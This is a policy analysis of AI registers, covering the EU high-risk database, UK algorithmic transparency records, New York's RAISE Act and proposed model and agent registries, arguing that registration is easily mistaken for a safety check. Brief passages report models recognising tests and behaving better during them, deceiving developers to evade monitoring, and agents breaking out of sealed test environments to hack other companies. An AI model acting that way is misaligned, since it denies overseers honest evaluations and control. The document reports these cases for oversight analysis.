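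Self-assessment can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies develop 1,000 hiring tools and 700 are sound. If the companies' own assessments stop half of the unsound tools and none of the sound ones, 850 tools reach the market and 82% of them are sound. If outside assessors stopped 90% of the unsound tools instead, the figure would be 96%. A buyer who wrongly assumes that there was an outside assessor overestimates the chance that a tool is sound by about 14 percentage points, but is still better off than in a market with no assessments, where the figure would be 70%.

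The number of unsound tools a company stops will depend partly on what it risks by being careless. National authorities supervise most systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises many of those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to give access to a system. A company can be fined for giving the office false information in reply to a request, and can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income for refusing an inspection. The office must also publish its decisions on companies that broke the rules.

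Like the SEC's examinations of registered advisers, inspections under these powers could make a register entry more informative, because a careless provider would risk being caught later. The European Union has acknowledged that its member states were late in setting up the authorities responsible for these inspections, and it is too early to know how many providers they will inspect.

### The law in December 2026

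The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards needed for providers' assessments were not ready.

Legislators did not postpone the article on registration, which is in a different part of the Act and still has a date of 2 August 2026. But the database was unfinished, and Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission did not expect to have it ready until the second half of 2027. Henning pointed out that the unchanged date could imply that companies still had to register by August 2026.

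A good argument against that reading is that the postponed provisions include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty to register high-risk systems may not cover any systems yet. A provider would also struggle to declare that its system meets requirements that are not in force. Under either reading, a seller who advertises an AI system today as "registered in the EU database" deserves some suspicion.

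The Omnibus also settled a dispute about registering systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules. A system with a use listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider decides whether its system qualifies. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole.

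The proposal failed, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that providers must still register these systems, although with less information. The European Commission's *Annex 8* shows that legislators deleted two of the nine items on the form. A provider still has to name the condition it thinks exempts its system, but it keeps the assessment behind that claim in its own files unless a national authority asks for it.

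The compromise keeps these systems visible to regulators, who could otherwise miss a provider that had rated its product's risk too low. But the database will hold both systems that providers have assessed against the Act's requirements and systems that providers decided didn't need assessing. Either kind of provider can truthfully say that its system is in the EU's database of high-risk AI. The San Diego company that listed its red light wrap as a heating lamp shows what can go wrong when sellers choose their own category.

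Even the Commission's trial site is confusing on this point. It first states that only high-risk systems have to register, then a few lines later states that exempt systems do too.

Some systems will be legally absent from the registers. If a provider lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned while legislators were still negotiating that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the law. Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for tools sold only to private employers. A company that doubts its product would pass has a reason to launch it early. Customers will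 not be able to treat a missing entry as a sign that a product is illegal, or even worse than a registered one.

### A hiring tool goes through the process

A hypothetical company plans an early 2028 launch for software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, and the company accepts that its tool is high-risk.

A company can assess and register an AI tool without an official running the software at any stage. Its engineers test the tool for bias and accuracy, write up the results and conclude that it meets the requirements. A director signs the declaration of conformity, and the company applies the CE mark. An employee then verifies the company's identity in the database, fills in the form, and submits the declaration and the instructions for use.

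The table shows what a customer could learn from the result.

| What the provider enters | What it is evidence of | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | A real company has taken responsibility for the tool | The company is competent or careful |
| Declaration of conformity | The company states that the tool meets the Act's requirements | An independent assessor agrees, or the tool ranks applicants fairly |
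| Instructions for use | What the company designed the tool to do | Employers use it in that way |
| Status, such as "on the market" | The company has not recorded a withdrawal or recall | An authority has inspected the tool and found no fault |

The declaration is useful if the tool turns out to reject women unfairly. Regulators can compare the signed statement with the company's test records, and a customer who sues may be able to use it too. This is Friedman's case for a register that helps the authorities find the responsible person. The declaration gives the company a reason to be truthful, but a buyer reading the entry can't tell whether that reason was strong enough.

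A job applicant would learn even less. A private employer does not have to register its use of the tool, so the applicant can find out that the tool exists but not that it ranked their CV. If a city council used it, the applicant could look up the council's entry and read the summaries of its impact assessments. The council writes these summaries itself, but they should at least describe how it uses the tool.

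Suppose instead the company argues that the tool is exempt because it only sorts applications for a human recruiter. The tool would not need a declaration of conformity, and its entry would name the exemption the company relied on. A recruiter in a hurry could easily see the two versions of the tool as equally "registered".

The European Commission's wording could reduce or worsen this confusion. On the listing page of its trial site, *High-risk AI systems*, the Commission invites users to view each system's "compliance status with the AI Act". The page contained 23 entries, apparently test data, including a hiring tool named "AI_BIAS" from a company called "AI Bias Provider". If the finished database still uses the phrase "compliance status", many readers will probably think the Commission has determined each system's compliance, when the provider has only declared it. Each entry also has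 an official-looking number, which a seller could print on a brochure.

The home page of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* has a similar problem. It describes the site as the "official database" that gives "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but the public will not see most private companies' use of AI, the policing systems in the secure section, or older products that the law doesn't yet cover. The site is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", so the Commission still has time to edit the page.

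### What Amsterdam and Helsinki started

A government that registers its own AI may want residents to trust its decisions about benefits, schools or policing, even though it has nothing to sell. Amsterdam and Helsinki were early examples, and by 2020 both had public registers describing some of the algorithms they used.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew lessons from them that year in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. Pi and colleagues place this article among research that treats registers as tools for transparency, which should support trust and public oversight. In this view, people can't object to an algorithm they have never heard of, but once a city records what its systems are for and where it uses them, residents and journalists can look for bias and hold the city responsible.

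Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen were more sceptical in *Dutch Comfort* (2022), an article on the limits of governing AI through city registers. Pi and colleagues cite them for the criticism that many registers are largely a performance. A city can appear open and accountable while publishing descriptions too general for anyone to understand or challenge a particular decision, which critics call "transparency theater".

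The two sides agree that a hidden algorithm is hard to challenge, but they differ on how much a register entry helps. Suppose a city publishes a page disclosing that it uses an algorithm to help select welfare claims for investigation. A claimant who reads it learns that the algorithm exists and could ask whether it was used in their case. But if the page leaves out how often the algorithm is wrong, which groups it selects most often and how to appeal, the claimant may come away with only the impression that the city has the algorithm under control.

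The critics' argument is strongest when a register is the city's main safeguard. If the city also audits its algorithms and answers complaints, a short register entry can be a useful introduction to that work. Residents would find it hard to tell from the register alone whether their city does these things.

The Dutch national register is searchable, and agencies fill in a common template, but Pi and colleagues describe it as voluntary, so an agency can leave out a system that it expects people to dislike. Someone who finds only harmless-looking tools in the register can't conclude that the Dutch government uses only harmless tools.

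### Britain's records

The British register operates under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began as a voluntary scheme in 2021. Since February 2024, central government departments and some other public bodies have had to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public.

Each record has two tiers. The first is a short overview for general readers, and the second gives more detail on how the tool works, its purpose and its impact. In the pilot, the government published only the first tier and intended to share the second on request. Both are now public by default. Visitors can search the records by organisation, function or stage of deployment, sign up for email updates, and send feedback.

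The body that uses the tool writes the record, and a senior official there is responsible for keeping it accurate and current. No outside regulator reviews it. Publishing a record is mandatory, but in a weaker sense than in China, because the requirement comes from government policy rather than a statute. A department that doesn't publish a record faces no penalty and can still use its tool.

Departments seem to have responded to the requirement, as the number of records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to about eighty by 2025. It is hard to judge whether eighty is a lot, because the number of tools that should be registered is unknown. Some records concern tools that may not need one. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology registered a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about human resources.

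According to Pi and colleagues, a House of Lords committee noted in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The current scheme has no such reviews or penalties.

### The domestic abuse tool

One early record concerned a tool meant to help police officers in Hampshire and the Thames Valley judge the risk of further domestic abuse. If such a tool wrongly rates a case as low-risk, officers may leave a victim without protection.

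The record, published in 2022, was detailed enough that a reader could reasonably have concluded that somebody had thought carefully about the project. It explained the tool's purpose, named the sources of the data used to build it and listed 46 risk factors. It did not contain an impact assessment, but the police wrote that they would provide one before they started using the tool.

When Pi and colleagues checked in 2025, the assessment still had not appeared, and the record still described the tool as pre-deployment, although the project had been put on hold. They knew about the hold only from other sources, and they cite a report by Amnesty International UK.

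The police may have had an innocent reason for the missing assessment, since they had promised it before deployment and, as far as the record shows, the tool was never deployed. But they failed to keep the record up to date, so someone who read it in 2025 could have thought that the tool was about to go into use and that an assessment was coming. The rules did little to prevent this. Bodies are supposed to update a record when a tool changes substantially, but they decide for themselves which changes are substantial, and there is no deadline.

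The same record is also the best argument for publishing unchecked entries. The police had published a promise, so three academics could later show that the police had not kept their own account up to date. Pi and colleagues also cite Amnesty's report as an example of campaigners using register data to investigate government algorithms. Without the record, outsiders might never have known which 46 factors the police had chosen or been able to question them.

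This kind of scrutiny has limits. Campaigners and academics have time for only a few high-profile systems, and they are more likely to examine a policing tool than one that miscalculates pensions. The gap in this record took about three years to appear in print, and anyone who finds the official page before the criticism may still be reassured. A public entry is a better safeguard when it makes specific claims that outsiders can test, such as a promised assessment or a list of data sources. A statement that a department "takes fairness seriously" may reassure readers just as much, but investigators cannot check it.

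The EU database will offer less of this protection in policing. A similar tool in an EU country would probably be registered in the secure section, where journalists and academics could not read the entry. Some secrecy is justified because criminals could exploit some details of how police systems work. But under Article 49, police forces do not have to enter the summaries of impact assessments that other public authorities must provide, even in the section that only officials can see. An official reading the entry would not find the document that was missing from the British record, and could not tell from it whether the police had written one.

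## New York's register of AI developers and proposals for model registries

The EU database will list AI systems by their uses, such as hiring. New York will soon list the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and a company can register without telling the state anything about safety.

New York's register of AI developers comes from the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the current version, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers, those that had revenues above $500 million with their affiliates in the previous calendar year, have to register.

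### What goes on the form

Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires large frontier developers to give every name they do business under, the addresses of their headquarters and New York offices, and a main contact and two backups for officials' questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

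None of this concerns safety, and the company doesn't have to name its models. Section 1428 lets the state office that runs the register decide what else the form must contain.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. Section 1428 gives the office no grounds for turning away a company that completes the form and pays. The scheme is therefore closer to Friedman's bare register than to a licence, although it bans large frontier developers from working unregistered.

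The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A year of fines would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. The state attorney general may be able to seek more, because a separate section covers failure to submit required documents.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. Readers will learn from it that a company trains very large models, earns a lot of money and has filed. Officials will also know from the filing who owns the company and whom to phone in an emergency.

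### The duties that do concern safety

The RAISE Act has other requirements that directly concern safety, but a company meets them separately from registration. The table lists the main ones.

| Duty | Who must do it | What it covers | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large frontier developers | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | The list of companies that filed |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Yes, with permitted redactions |
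| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers | Release date, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Summaries of risk from models used inside the company | Large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | No |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |

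The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company writes the framework itself and must then follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

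These duties give a company good reason to keep its promises, but they don't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company may comply with the law by following a modest framework, even though it would break the law by violating a strict one. The attorney general could still object to a framework that doesn't describe the ten subjects "in detail". Large developers must also report how far they involved outside evaluators, but they could presumably report that they involved none.

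The duties are narrow too. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong drug doses in separate conversations would fall outside the definition. A patient who trusted a chatbot's medical advice because its developer complied with the RAISE Act would be influenced by a halo effect, since compliance doesn't show that the advice is accurate.

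The public also cannot use the list to compare companies' safety records, because a developer that had reported three critical incidents would look the same on it as one that had reported none. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual report on incidents, which begins in 2028, will contain only anonymous totals. This secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since companies may report more frankly in private and some details could help attackers.

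### "AI safety registration portal"

New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026. In a press release, SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's office described the site as a portal for companies to "Register and Comply with RAISE Safety, Transparency and Reporting Requirements" and said that the RAISE Act requires developers to meet "strict" safety standards. A reader could take this to mean that the state has set a test and that registered companies have passed it.

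Some headlines also made registration sound like a safety check. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) called the portal "the enforcement mechanism for the RAISE Act", but the portal is where companies file, and the attorney general brings the larger enforcement cases. WRFA, a local radio station, had earlier published *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). A local news site used a plainer headline, *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

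The governor also announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on the same day. The center, based at Binghamton University, is to bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems independently. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine whether people can manipulate the systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Shanklin (2026) covered the announcement for the technology site Engadget in *New York will independently test AI models*. Someone who read about both announcements could easily conclude, wrongly, that New York tests a company's models before registering it.

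The center may eventually provide a real check. According to Chip Dispatch, it will work with the registration office to review companies' safety frameworks. But section 1428 doesn't delay a filing until that review is done, or allow the office to remove a company from the list if the review goes badly. Developers have to register by 1 January, less than two months after the center's launch, so some will probably be on the list before anyone at the center has read their frameworks.

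The registration office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is also new and belongs to the state's financial regulator. Spangler reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be its deputy director (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the Act, and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

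A small staff matters less here than for the FDA's food inspections. If only a handful of developers register, a few capable people could read every framework closely. They would need time and technical knowledge, which the center could help provide.

State lawmakers may also change what registered developers have to do. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would require independent, state-licensed audits. An Illinois law that starts in 2027 already includes independent compliance audits, according to Chip Dispatch. A developer on New York's list could therefore undergo an audit under Illinois law that New York does not require, and a customer who saw only New York's list would not know about it.

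### Can a company advertise its registration?

American investment advisers may not claim that the government has approved them, and a seller may not use a device maker's registration to imply approval of the device. Section 1428 has no similar ban and no statement that registration is not an endorsement.

The nearest rule, in the section on transparency, bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

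If a developer advertised that New York had confirmed its model could not help anyone build a weapon, that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could act on it. But the developer probably wouldn't break the rule by selling a homework helper with the line "registered with New York's AI safety office", even if parents took it to mean that the state had tested the product. The line would be true, and it doesn't mention catastrophes or the company's framework.

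The rule also covers only frontier developers. Thousands of companies build apps on other companies' models, and one of them could advertise its app as "powered by a New York-registered AI developer". As with China's registered apps, the claim could be accurate even if officials had never looked at the app.

General laws against deceptive advertising may still cover such claims. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) confirms that the Act's duties add to those under other laws. DIGIT can also make rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might be able to add a ban without waiting for the legislature. A misled customer could not sue under the Act itself, which creates no private right of action.

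It is too early to say whether companies will advertise that they are registered. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported on 12 November that the portal was behind a login and that the state had not announced which companies had registered.

### A confidential registry with a ban on everything else

Others have proposed registers that would hold far more information. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Hadfield is a law scholar who had advised OpenAI, Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

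Under the proposal, developers would have to tell the government about each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Officials would keep the details confidential to protect trade secrets. Developers would not hand over the model itself, and registration would not have to impose other obligations at first.

Customers would help enforce the plan. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, as well as selling one, so businesses could ask a developer for evidence that its model was registered. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description could lose its registration, and its customers would then have to stop using the model. This power would be similar to the FDA's power to suspend a food plant's registration, except that officials would use it because of a bad filing rather than a dangerous product.

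Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate the "good guys", who are willing to follow a simple rule, from those who might deserve closer attention. This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, as it was with unregistered drones, but a customer learns little from it about registered models, because a well-meaning company can train a dangerous model by accident. And if the ban works and every developer registers, registration will no longer distinguish the two groups.

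The comparison with company registration has a similar weakness. Hadfield and colleagues say that companies register so that people can be confident they are not dealing with a sham or a front for crime. The false adviser filings show that registration may give little basis for that confidence when nobody verifies the entries.

### A fuller entry for each model

The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, which has Hadfield as a co-author, develops this idea in much more detail. Besides the developer's details, an entry would include the following:

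- the model's size, architecture and functions, and whether it is open-source
- the computing power, hardware and data used to train it
- the security measures that protect it
- the methods and results of any tests the developer ran
- how the developer monitors the model after release

An official who could read such an entry would know far more about a model than New York's form would reveal. But the developer would still be describing its own product. The word "any" means the entry would include results only from tests the developer chose to run, so a short list of good results could mean that the model is safe or that the developer ran few tests.

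The proposal recommends keeping the registry reasonably confidential and having companies that use frontier models verify that those models are registered. Officials would then have a long description of each model, while most buyers could confirm only that it was registered. Buyers who have to check for registration before every purchase may gradually come to treat it as the safety check, because it would be the only thing they could see and the only thing the law required them to check.

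McKernon and colleagues model their registry on several others. Some, like the FDA's register of food plants, involve no judgement before entry. Others involve a good deal:

- Companies that make or import chemicals in the European Union must register them with toxicology data, which authorities evaluate, and some substances need special authorisation.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products containing nuclear material and regularly inspects their manufacturers.
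- Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects them and checks the backgrounds of key staff.

The paper's proposed registry doesn't include licences or mandatory safety standards, so the comparison with other industries could mislead a reader who knows them. Someone who works in a registered pathogen laboratory has dealt with inspectors, and might reasonably assume that a "registered" AI model had been inspected too. The paper's list of drawbacks doesn't include this kind of mistake.

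Those proposing model registries expect them to support stricter rules later. A registry could be combined with compulsory incident reports, outside evaluations or licences for some models. The meaning of "registered" would then change over time, so a buyer would need to know which rules applied when a model was registered.

### Registers for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal, such as booking travel or moving money, without a person approving each step. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering agents individually. They point out that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does.

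In this design, each agent has an entry that ties it to an identified person or organisation. The entry is linked to a machine-readable contract, and software checks the agent's actions against it as they happen. The responsible party can also revoke the agent's authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch".

The first part of this proposal serves the same purpose as Friedman's taxi number: if an agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can find out whom to sue. The contract goes further than anything in New York's register, because it could stop some harmful actions before they happen. But its effectiveness would depend on how well its drafters had anticipated what the agent might do, and an agent can still make a foolish purchase within its authority.

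One proposal is that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems. A company that followed this advice might let a registered agent in with fewer questions. That would be reasonable if the company mainly wanted someone to hold responsible, but a mistake if it was worried about whether the agent was reliable. The proposal is still untested, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

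### Why an AI entry goes out of date

AI models can change after they are listed, and agents are an extreme example. Within a year, a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or replace it, whereas a bedpan stays the same after its maker lists it.

New York's registration rules barely account for this. A developer renews its filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information it reported changes materially. That information consists of names, addresses and owners, so releasing a much more powerful model does not necessarily require a new filing. A company could release several generations of models under one filing. It would have to publish a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but the company's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. British public bodies have similar discretion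 over their algorithm records, and the domestic abuse tool is an example of what can result.

The registry McKernon and colleagues propose would be better than New York's, with an entry for each qualifying model and updates twice a year. But to reduce paperwork, it would group models into families and let developers update the information for only the most capable ones. A customer might then be using a cheaper model from the same family whose details nobody had updated.

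Even an unchanged model can behave differently in a new setting. Hadfield and colleagues stress that a model's abilities depend partly on the people and organisations that use it, in ways nobody can fully predict. Any description written before release will therefore miss some of what the model does.

The second problem, which more frequent updates would not solve, is that no test settles whether a general-purpose model is safe. An examiner can test a pacemaker against a fairly definite list of ways it might fail, but there is no such list for a model that writes code, answers medical questions and runs other software. If the model passes a test for help with biological weapons, the examiner has learned little about its hacking ability. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues found tests of capability too weak to decide which models should register, so they suggested using size, computing power and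 the amount of training data instead. These are clues to how powerful a model is. A large number in one of those fields is a reason to examine the model, but it does not show that anyone has done so.

Testing has developed since then, but the governor's office still called assessing AI safety a "fundamental and growing challenge" when it launched the New York center.

The third problem, which has no real counterpart among masks or food plants, is that some models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better during a test than afterwards, a good result is weaker evidence than it looks.

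As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 models would behave dangerously in use, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models that behave normally while being tested. If none of them recognises the test, two dangerous models pass along with the 80 safe ones, so about 98% of the models that pass are safe. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, 11 pass and the figure falls to about 88%. That is still better than the 80% with no test, but someone relying on the test's published accuracy would be about 10 percentage points too confident.

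New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes incidents in tests designed to provoke the behaviour. A developer has to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the developer's entry on the public list would stay the same.

### Reasons to expect a misreading, and reasons to doubt it

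People might well take a ban on unregistered models as proof that registered ones are safe, because authorities examine many products, such as new drugs, before allowing their sale. Under the plan by Hadfield and colleagues, a hospital would break the law by using an unregistered model. Its lawyers would tell staff to use only registered models, and after hearing this a few times, staff could easily forget what registration was for.

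Developers might also have reasons to mention their registration. The largest are already famous and would gain little from being listed on a state website, but a salesperson could say of a smaller rival, "We're registered with New York, and they aren't." The rival might have no duty to register because it earns less than $500 million. The claim would be true, but the customer would probably conclude, wrongly, that the state had checked the registered company's safety.

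App makers have more to gain from official-sounding status, since most have no reputation to rely on. If that status is most useful to the weakest of them, the result could be the adverse selection Edelman found among websites with privacy seals.

Several facts about frontier AI may make people less likely to mistake registration for a safety check. One is that registry entries would be confidential, which helps somewhat because a company couldn't link to a page of official-looking detail, as mask sellers did with the FDA's database. But only the contents would be secret. Both registry proposals depend on customers being able to find out whether a model is registered, and New York's list of developers will be public.

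The small number of registrants is a better reason for doubt. Sham investment advisers could hide among thousands of similar entries, but journalists will recognise almost every name on New York's list and would quickly notice a strange one. Joining could also be expensive, because registrants have to share the cost of running the office and there are few of them.

Business buyers may also be harder to mislead, since their technical staff can read a developer's published risk assessments. But members of the public use the same models, and people who know a product well may still not know what its registration involves, as the importers of medical devices showed.

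People may also be too worried about AI for a list to reassure them. Spangler reports that the September announcement followed several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. New York asks for these companies' details because their models could cause a catastrophe, so someone who had read about those incidents might even take a listing as a warning. That reading would be closer to the law's purpose than the idea that the state has found the models safe.

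## Designing an AI register that does not overstate its checks

Before any company files, the designers of an AI register can make readers less likely to mistake registration for a safety check. Each remedy has a drawback, though, and some make others less effective.

### A name that describes the contents

A heading such as "developers that have filed contact details" leaves little doubt about what a listing means. The text of New York's law published by the New York State Senate uses similar wording. Companies file a "disclosure statement", and the state lists the developers "who have filed disclosure statements". The emphasis on safety came from the publicity for the website.

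Google has changed a misleading label on a much larger scale. Its Chrome browser used to show the green word "Secure" beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders reading what a visitor types, but it does not show that the site is honest. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use it. Search Engine Journal reports that Google proposed dropping the word in 2018. A padlock icon remained, but only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research understood precisely what it meant, so the word was only part of the problem.

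A precise name is easy to adopt, but an authority can't make anyone else use it. Headline writers and salespeople will shorten it to "registered AI developers", much as journalists reported China's blockchain filings as approvals within days of officials denying that they were. The name must also be updated when the law changes. If New York later made an independent audit a condition of listing, a heading about contact details would understate the scrutiny a listed company had undergone.

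### No seal and no advertising

An authority can also give sellers nothing to display by issuing no logo or certificate, and the law would ban companies from mentioning their registration in adverts. The American rules for advisers and device makers are less strict. They ban implying approval but normally allow a plain statement of registration. For AI, the ban would also have to cover app makers who advertise that their supplier is registered. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers who don't comply with a registry a percentage of their annual turnover, and a legislature could set the penalty for advertising registration in the same way.

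Google's padlock icon shows how much a small mark can affect trust. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users, 89% of whom misunderstood the icon. Each person saw an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random. Of those who saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% for the neutral icon and 50% for no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

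Although the order was imaginary, the figures also suggest that withdrawing a mark can drive people away from honest businesses. The shop was legitimate, and many of the people who turned away said they did so because the padlock was missing. Nobody expects a seal from a new AI register, so it would be much easier never to issue one than to withdraw it later.

A complete ban on companies saying that their models are registered would stop them from making a true statement, and in the United States they would probably challenge it as a restriction on free speech. The ban would also be awkward if customers had to confirm that a model was registered before using it. One compromise is to let a developer answer a customer's direct question with a link to the official entry, where the customer would also see what the authority had not checked.

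### What to keep secret

A confidential register gives sellers even less to show buyers. The public cannot search the FAA's register for a drone's owner, and there is little sign that people mistake drone registration for a safety check.

Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny. Academics found the gaps in the British police record only because it was public. New York keeps developers' incident reports secret, so journalists can't compare them with what the companies say in public.

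Keeping a register's details secret may not stop businesses from treating registration as a sign that a model is safe. Under the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, businesses would still see that a model was registered, but not the details that might make them doubt its safety.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. More officials would read the reports, and one state might notice a problem that another had missed, but buyers would know no more than before.

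It makes more sense to decide item by item what to publish. A developer has good reason to hide how it protects a model from theft, but an authority can disclose that it has not examined that protection without revealing a trade secret.

### Who checked each item

Each item in an entry could carry one of three labels: "stated by the developer", "checked by the office", or "not examined" if neither has supplied information. Each label would include the date and model version it applies to.

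Without such labels, a registrant's answer can look like an official finding. Consumerist's *Reminder* (2017) explains that ClinicalTrials.gov asks a study's sponsors whether an ethics board has approved it, if approval is required, so a patient who sees "yes" is reading the sponsor's own answer.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier system, which assigns identification codes to companies and other organisations, already labels its records in this way, using three grades explained in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2026). At the end of February 2026, code issuers had matched every detail in 87.64% of records against public sources, such as business registries. In another 3.86%, they could not match one or more details. The remaining 8.5% had no public source, so the information came only from the organisation. Each record also identifies the source the issuer used.

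Officials would have much less to check an AI register's entries against. They can compare a developer's address with a business registry, but no registry records whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Most safety entries would probably be labeled "stated by the developer" for years.

Developers might complain that this label casts doubt on honest statements. A more serious worry is that the word "checked" leads readers to trust claims that nobody checked. A shell company with its paperwork in order could presumably earn the top grade in the identifier system, because the issuers compare names and addresses and don't judge honesty. Similarly, someone who sees that an office confirmed a developer's address may trust the test results two lines below. People in the padlock study became more willing to order after they saw a page of details that described the connection as secure.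 An entry should therefore begin with the most important thing nobody has checked.

### Incidents and penalties

An entry could also show serious incidents, fines and suspensions. This might have helped investors in London Capital & Finance, who found no warning on the regulator's register even though the regulator had repeatedly asked the company to correct its adverts.

The American industry body FINRA runs a similar service for stockbrokers called BrokerCheck, a public database that includes allegations of misconduct. Brokers can ask to have an allegation erased. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of all allegations. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. The paper also found that brokers who had previously had allegations erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average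 broker to commit new misconduct, so the database was losing some of its most useful warnings.

An AI register should keep a confirmed finding on the entry after the developer fixes the problem, and add a note about the fix. The office would also need a fair way to deal with false accusations, which would take staff and probably lawyers.

Companies with bad records may move elsewhere. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, studied what happened after FINRA proposed rules to nudge "bad" brokers out of the industry. Thousands of high-risk brokers left FINRA's regime, but most stayed in financial services, typically registered with state regulators to sell insurance. An AI developer could similarly release its next model through an affiliate with a clean record, so the register's entries would have to link companies that share an owner.

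Many people will not look at the record anyway. In FINRA Foundation research, 36% of investors who used social media had checked a financial professional's background, compared with 14% of other investors.

The hardest problem is that publishing incidents can discourage developers from reporting them, because a developer that reported three incidents would look worse than one that hid its incidents. The office could publish penalties straight away but hold back incidents until it has investigated them. It should also write "no incidents reported" instead of "no incidents", because it can't know about the ones that nobody reported.

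### Expiry, changes and suspension

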